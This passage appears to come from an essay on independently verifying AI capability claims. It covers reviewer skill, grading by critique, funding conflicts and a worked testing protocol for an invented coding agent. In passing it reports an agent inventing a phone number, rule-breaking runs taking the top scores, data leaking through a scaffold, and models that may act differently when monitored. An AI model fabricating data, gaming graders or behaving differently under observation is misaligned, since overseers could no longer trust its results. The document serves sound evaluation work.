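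None of these experiments tested whether magicians can catch a cheat, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Diaconis and Gardner found weaknesses that scientists had missed. But Hutchinson (1989), in *Being a magician wasn’t necessarily sufficient to see through the trickery*, cautions against assuming that any magician could see through Geller. Girard's seven illusionists are another reason for caution, if they were as well placed as Crussard believed.

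No single profession has the equivalent skill for AI. Security researchers know how programs get round restrictions, and people who build benchmarks know how test answers leak. Professional robot operators may recognise the small delays of remote control. A mathematician who knows the older literature can tell when a "new" proof was published decades ago. Evaluators should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the particular kind of claim, since a famous AI researcher may be no better at spotting a staged demonstration than a famous physicist was at spotting fake spoon-bending.

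Evaluators can also test reviewers by planting faults in a practice evaluation, such as a readable answer file or a grader that accepts empty work. If a candidate finds 16 of 20 planted faults, her true detection rate for faults like these is probably between 56% and 94%. Although that range is wide, the test result is better evidence of her ability than her reputation is.

### Attacking the grading

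Checking an entire proof or a large program may take an expert weeks, while checking one alleged mistake in it can take minutes. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use this difference to compare AI models on mathematics that people would struggle to grade in full:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults, and the question survives only if nobody proves that it is badly posed or that the answer is wrong.
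2. A second model answers the question.
3. The first model accepts this answer or attacks it, and an attack must point to something specific, such as a false step or a counterexample.
4. Models that are not involved in the dispute vote on the attack. If they disagree, people decide that narrow point.

An answer counts as correct if no attack on it succeeds. In a trial with eight models, this method produced scores that broadly agreed with those from ordinary benchmarks.

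An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge, since better critics might find more errors. If a system gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and the critics catch 40 of the wrong ones, it will score 60% instead of 50%. Evaluators can estimate how much the critics miss by mixing in answers they know are wrong. Scoring answers by whether they survive criticism also works poorly where mistakes have no short proof, as with the quality of an essay.

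An answer can also fail under these rules because it is too obscure to check. That is reasonable if the claim is that the system writes usable proofs, but failing such answers could hide an ability to find proofs. The grading critic should therefore look at rejected answers as well as accepted ones.

### Who pays the reviewer, and who may publish?

Even a skilled and honest reviewer may need money, access or permission to publish from the company she reviews. Current evaluators depend on developers in different ways. Developers do not fund government bodies such as AISI and CAISI, though governments have their own reasons to favour or criticise a company. AVERI, a non-profit institute that tested a Google model in a secure enclave, had to accept that it could not read all of Google's code.

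METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has not charged developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, which was not true of its other published reports. Readers can take that into account, but they still cannot know how the report would have differed without the approval requirement.

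Letting the developer veto publication does the same damage as letting it hide failed runs. A developer who hires ten reviewers and can suppress their reports may well get one good report to publish, even for a weak system. The contract should let the reviewer publish her verdict, whatever it is, after a fixed period in which the developer can correct mistakes and ask her to remove trade secrets. She should also list what she asked to see and didn't get.

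Developers' written policies give little assurance of independent checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

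These scores call for some caution because the criteria build on an earlier proposal led by one of the same authors, they come from industries that have had decades to develop their rules, and a company may do more outside testing than it promises in writing. But the vagueness matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a promise that a company "may consider" something is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the improvement would require only promises that a competitor has already made.

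### Cost, hostility and secrecy

A minor product claim wouldn't need all four kinds of reviewer. But the explainer's list may take an afternoon, and an imitator can work on a copy of the test without delaying anything. Evaluators can reserve the observer and a full attack on the grading for claims that will influence a safety decision or a large purchase.

Psychics often say that hostile observers put them off. Rasmusen's *A Test for Spiritualists and Purported ESP Adepts* proposes running 100 sessions and hiding a magician in ten of them, without telling the psychic which ten. The psychic then has little reason to be nervous in any particular session, and can't choose to behave honestly only when the magician is watching. Everyone should consent in advance to the possibility of a hidden observer. Ten sessions may not be enough to catch an occasional cheat. If the psychic cheats in one session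 out of five and the magician spots half of the tricks, the magician has about a 65% chance of catching at least one.

A model that detects monitoring may behave differently, and the company's engineers may well resent being watched. Auditing a random tenth of the runs in full would disturb the engineers less than constant supervision. A reviewer can also reduce hostility by criticizing the test rather than the people. For example, both sides can check whether the operator could see the answers, but showing that the operator cheated takes much more evidence.

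Developers have legitimate secrets, and so do evaluators who keep their test questions private. A confidentiality agreement can protect both, but it should cover named files and not the reviewer's verdict. If a developer won't let any outsider examine something the claim depends on, the reviewer should mark that part of the claim as unverified, without implying that it is false.

### When the reviewer has a side

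Many people who are willing to do this work already have an opinion. Randi and Gardner were committed sceptics. Phillips complained that Gardner wrote at length about the early errors of Phillips's laboratory but said very little about its later, fraud-free experiments. In AI, a company's most knowledgeable critic may work for its competitor. Marro and colleagues, who developed the grading method, disclose that three of them work for Microsoft, which makes one of the models they ranked.

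Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave few people who know enough to find the faults. Another solution is *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design a test together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. Blackmore and Sargent had hoped to do something like this in Cambridge, each running sessions with the same procedure and the same subjects. If only Sargent's sessions had succeeded, they would have known to look for the cause in what the experimenters did differently.

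This approach would suit the dispute over whether much smaller models can match Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. Each side could choose half of the programs and record how many flaws it expects each system to find. An outsider would then run both systems from start to finish. If the predictions were similar, the two sides would learn that they disagree about how to describe the result rather than about what the models can do. They could then look for a test on which their predictions differ.

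Opponents can still share a blind spot. Two AI companies may argue over whose model is better while both benefit from a benchmark that makes all models look strong. They can also agree to drop a control that both find inconvenient. An outside explainer should therefore read the joint protocol before the companies sign it, and the published version should list the controls that either side refused.

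## What would a full protocol look like for one claim?

Suppose the maker of Tern, the invented coding agent, announces that a new version, Tern 3, repairs 60% of real faults in unfamiliar software without human help. The maker and an outside laboratory agree to test this. Their protocol is a proposal that combines practices other evaluators have used separately.

### Write the claim

The announcement leaves most of its words open, so the two sides define them first:

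| Words | Agreed meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Tern 3 | One frozen copy, with a named model and the scaffold that customers get |
| Real faults | Faults that users reported and programmers later fixed |
| Unfamiliar software | Open-source projects that the maker did not use for tuning, with faults reported after the model's training ended |
| Repairs | The program passes hidden tests that it failed before |
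| 60% | The share of faults repaired with one attempt each, within three hours and $20 of computing |
| Without human help | Nobody gives Tern information or makes a decision for it after it receives the fault report |

"Repairs" is the hardest word to define, because a fix can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. After adjustment for this strictness, the automated scores were still about 24 points higher than the maintainers' approval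 rates. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the study does not show that they could not satisfy a maintainer.

The laboratory therefore uses hidden tests for the main result and reports the maintainers' verdict separately, next to their verdict on human fixes.

The dollar limit needs a definition too. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the costs of published agent runs from records of the text each model had processed. One run's published cost was $489, but the recalculated cost was $42, because the two calculations differed in how they treated text that the provider had stored and reused.

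### List the counter-explanations

Next, the two sides write down how Tern could reach 60% without the claimed ability:

| Counter-explanation | Control |
| --- | --- |
| The model remembers the published fix | Recent faults and no internet access |
| The scaffold contains answers | A reviewer searches its files for material from the chosen projects |
| The hidden tests accept bad repairs | A reviewer submits the programs unchanged |
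| Someone at the maker helps | The laboratory records every connection to the maker's servers |
| Tern gets extra attempts | The laboratory's software accepts one submission per fault |
| The faults are unusually easy | An outsider draws them at random |

The second and third rows describe things that have happened. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one scaffold had to be excluded after an automated analysis of its logs revealed leaked data. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of an airline customer-service test.

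### Draw the faults

The laboratory lists every eligible fault. An outsider then picks 150 projects at random and one fault from each. Engineers check all 150 faults before Tern receives any, because many will be unusable. If about 30% are broken, as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, about 105 will be usable. The laboratory keeps the first 100 usable faults in the order drawn.

As a positive control, the laboratory runs the human fix for each fault through the hidden tests and discards the fault if the fix fails. OpenAI's audit had a practice worth copying: five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own opinions before reading the automated analysis. The audit also used records of models' attempts at the tasks, but Tern's checkers should not see Tern's attempts, since they could then discard faults because Tern had failed on them.

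### Set the threshold

The older Tern repaired about 42% of faults in its test, so the two sides choose 40% as the rival hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the new version is no real improvement. They set the pass mark at 51 out of 100.

If a system repairs each fault with probability *p*, the probability that it repairs exactly *k* of 100 is C(100, *k*)*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. Adding this up for *k* from 51 to 100 gives a 1.7% chance that a system with *p* = 0.4 wrongly passes. Adding it up for *k* from 0 to 50 gives a 2.7% chance that a system with *p* = 0.6 wrongly fails.

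A pass is therefore good evidence against 40%, but it does not establish 60%, because a 50% system would pass about 46% of the time. Telling 60% from 50% as reliably would take about 400 faults. Even large differences are often not statistically significant in small tests. Srinivasan and Menzies compared two agent runs on the same 48 tasks, one costing $34 and the other $171. The $171 run scored 14.6 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

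The error rates of 1.7% and 2.7% also assume that each result is independent of the others. Faults in the same project tend to be solved or missed together, which is why *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) included an analysis that treated its 15 projects, rather than the individual tasks, as the units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the usual correction. If results come in groups of *m* with a correlation of *ρ* within each group, divide the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* to get the equivalent number of independent ones. With the pass mark still at 51, the error rates become roughly:

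| Where the 100 results come from | Correlation | Equivalent independent results | 40% system passes | 60% system fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 projects, one fault each | None | 100 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 20 projects, five faults each | 0.2 | 56 | 5% | 7% |
| 10 projects, ten faults each | 0.2 | 36 | 10% | 12% |
| 20 faults, five attempts each | 0.71 | 26 | 14% | 16% |

The 0.2 is only an illustration, but the 0.71 comes from *Continue or Restart?* (2026), which found a correlation at least that high between attempts at the same fault in all four of its collections of agent runs. Shared projects can also have a large effect. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that its agent repaired 374 of 500 faults (74.8%, with a 95% interval of 70.8% to 78.4%). Nearly half of those faults came from one project, and allowing for shared projects widened the interval to 67.0% to 79.8%, about as wide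 as 176 independent faults would give.

Retries cause a different problem if a fault counts as repaired when any attempt succeeds. If the correlation between attempts on the same fault is 0.71, a system that repairs 40% of faults in one attempt would repair about 47% in two, and its chance of passing would rise from 1.7% to about 24%.

The laboratory can legitimately run all 100 faults five times and average the results, but at the same correlation this would reduce the standard error for a system with a 40% or 60% success rate only from 4.9 points to 4.3. The repeats are more useful for showing how consistent the agent is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run picked. Scores of 50 and 51 are therefore practically the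 same evidence, even though one fails and the other passes, so the laboratory should always publish the score.

### Assign the roles, run and grade

Both sides sign the protocol before the outsider draws the faults. The operator does not see the human fixes, and the maintainers do not know who wrote each fix. Adversarial reviewers look for flaws in the test at every stage.

The laboratory starts with a dry run on practice faults. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, did two dry runs before asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The dry runs exposed several defects in the set-up, which took about eight hours of staff time and $50 of computing.

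Their main run also shows why someone has to judge whether an agent worked "without human help". The agent published the app, but people intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's own fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. In Tern's test, someone independent of the maker classifies each intervention before learning whether the repair passed. If the laboratory's own equipment fails, the laboratory repeats the run once. Any other crash counts as a failure.

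An agent may also avoid asking for help when it should ask. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable human input. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. They suspect their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the number.

Reviewers check the successful runs for broken rules before anyone announces a score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Only ten of 312 runs broke the rules about using data, but those ten included the seven highest scores.

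### Publish one page

After the test, the laboratory publishes a one-page report with the signed protocol and the logs attached. For a clean pass, it might contain:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Tern 3 repairs 60% of real faults in unfamiliar software without human help, as the protocol defines these words |
| System | Tern 3.0, frozen before the draw, with the hash of the copy |
| Faults | 150 drawn by an outsider; 44 discarded before the run; the first 100 of the rest used |
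| Pass mark | 51, set before the draw |
| Result | 63 of 100 (95% interval: 53% to 72%) |
| Attempts | One per fault; two runs repeated after a power cut at the laboratory |
| Human help | None found; connection records cover all 100 runs |
| Blinding | Operator blind to the human fixes; maintainers blind to the author |
| Maintainers' verdict | Would accept 44 of Tern's fixes and 71 of the 100 human ones |
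| Shortcuts | None found in the 63 successful runs |
| Cost | $170 of computing and 300 hours of work |
| Not verified | Whether the maker had tuned Tern on any of the 100 projects |

### Three possible results

In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) proposes that computer science journals and conferences have an AI system run the authors' code and label each claim as scoped (it holds within stated limits), partial or unsupported. Human reviewers would then judge the work from the system's report. These labels also suit Tern's results.

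With 63 repairs and no human help, the claim holds only for faults of the kind tested. A system that repairs 40% of such faults would do this well only about three times in a million. The result is consistent with a rate of 60%, though the true rate could be as low as 53%. The maker may advertise the result for these faults, but it may not say that Tern does 63% of a programmer's job or assume the same rate for a bank's private software, since the test included neither.

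Suppose Tern repairs 58 faults, but the laboratory finds from the connection records that one of the maker's engineers logged in during two of the successful runs. He restarted a frozen process in one and told Tern which file to look at in the other. The maker disclosed neither. Counting both runs as failures leaves 56, which is still above the pass mark. But this correction is enough only if there were no other interventions. If the records cover all 100 runs, the laboratory can be fairly confident that there were none. If it checked 20 runs at random and found two interventions, its best estimate would be ten in all 100, and there could plausibly be about 30.

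The test then supports only a partial claim, that Tern repaired 58 faults with an engineer available. The maker cannot claim a pass "without human help", because the protocol required it to report every intervention. It can try again with new faults and no access for its engineers. The records do not prove that the maker meant to cheat, since the engineer may have thought that a restart did not count as help, although naming the file plainly did.

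In the third case, Tern repairs 44 faults, and its maker plausibly blames the scaffold. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared scaffolds on the same model, and the better one repaired 17.2 percentage points more of the faults on SWE-bench Verified and 13.0 more on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the scaffolds differed only in how they managed the limited text the model could take in at once. An extra 17 points would bring Tern to 61%.

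The maker had claimed 60% for Tern with this scaffold, had approved the frozen copy and had seen it work on the practice faults. The 95% interval is 35% to 54%, so the claim is unsupported for the product that customers get. The result does not rule out the same model reaching 60% with a better scaffold. If the laboratory had installed the wrong version, the test would be void rather than failed.

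To test its explanation, the maker can repair the scaffold and submit it for a new test on 100 new faults. Running the old scaffold on the same faults would show whether the repair made the difference. The laboratory should publish both the original test and the new one, because a system with a 40% success rate has a 3.3% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

### A lighter test for a launch, a fuller one for safety

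The computing for such a test can be cheap. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list costs of $715 to $935 for running three leading models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so 100 similar tasks would cost about $140 to $190. But costs vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a range of $4 to $1,600 for 50 coding tasks, or up to $32 per task.

People cost much more. The hours in this table are rough guesses, priced at $100 each:

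| | Product launch | Worked example | Safety decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Who runs Tern | The maker, with full logs sent to an outsider | The laboratory | The laboratory, with a model free of customer filters |
| Attempts per fault | One | One | Five, after outsiders have tried three scaffolds on practice faults |
| Engineers checking each fault | One | Two | Five |
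| Maintainers' review | No | Yes | Optional |
| Agent runs | 50 | 100 | About 1,250, including practice |
| Computing | $70–$95 | $140–$190 | $1,800–$40,000 |
| Work | 55 hours | 300 hours | 1,100 hours |
| Total | About $5,600 | About $30,000 | About $110,000–$150,000 |

In the launch version, a pass mark of 26 out of 50 would wrongly pass a system with a true success rate of 40% in 5.7% of cases, and wrongly fail one with a true success rate of 60% in 9.8% of cases. That is good enough for an advertisement and much better than some current practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark and, according to Ganhotra, disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

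A safety decision might depend on the same ability, because an agent that understands a fault well enough to repair it may also be able to exploit it. In that case, the worse mistake is to conclude that a capable system is harmless. With one attempt per fault, lowering the pass mark to 46 out of 100 cuts the chance of missing a system that repairs 60% of faults from 2.7% to 0.2%, but a system that repairs 40% would then pass 13% of the time.

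Kaur explains how to choose the mark. If missing a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a reassuring result must shift the odds by a factor of at least 100. A failure shifts them by a factor of only about 36 if the mark is 51, but by about 500 if it is 46. Both figures assume the test brings out the model's full ability, which is why the safety version devotes so much effort to elicitation.

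The full cost is high for a university but modest for a government. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new models may cost millions of dollars a year. Saving on computing would help little with this test. Shi and colleagues cut the text that models process by about 30% by predicting the outcomes of runs and stopping many of them early. In the worked example, that would save about $50, and the two sides could dispute the score because some outcomes were predicted.

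### What existing checklists leave out

Several recent checklists cover parts of the one-page report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to describe the prompts, tools and scaffold, and whether the score is, for example, the best of five attempts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain any difference between the resources they planned to use and those they used. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a shared data format that stores costs and scaffolds alongside scores.

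*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes six things that every report on an agent should contain. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on five kinds of disclosure. The eight papers about agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none gave the cost of running the models, though a single person did all the scoring. These two lists, Kaur's template and the recommendations by Kapoor and colleagues compare with the one-page report as follows:

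| Does it ask for... | *World-Acting Systems* | Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Kaur | Kapoor and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human help during the run? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Number of attempts? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where feasible |
| A success threshold set beforehand? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cost? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who was blind, and to what? | No | No | No | No |
| Counter-explanations still open? | No | No | No | No |

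Some of these gaps are reasonable. Kaur's template is for tests that look for harmful answers, and blinding the grader matters little when software does the grading. But readers of Tern's result need the last two rows to judge whether the maintainers favoured human fixes and whether the maker might have tuned Tern on the chosen projects. Adding those rows to a checklist developers already use would probably be easier than persuading them to adopt a new one.
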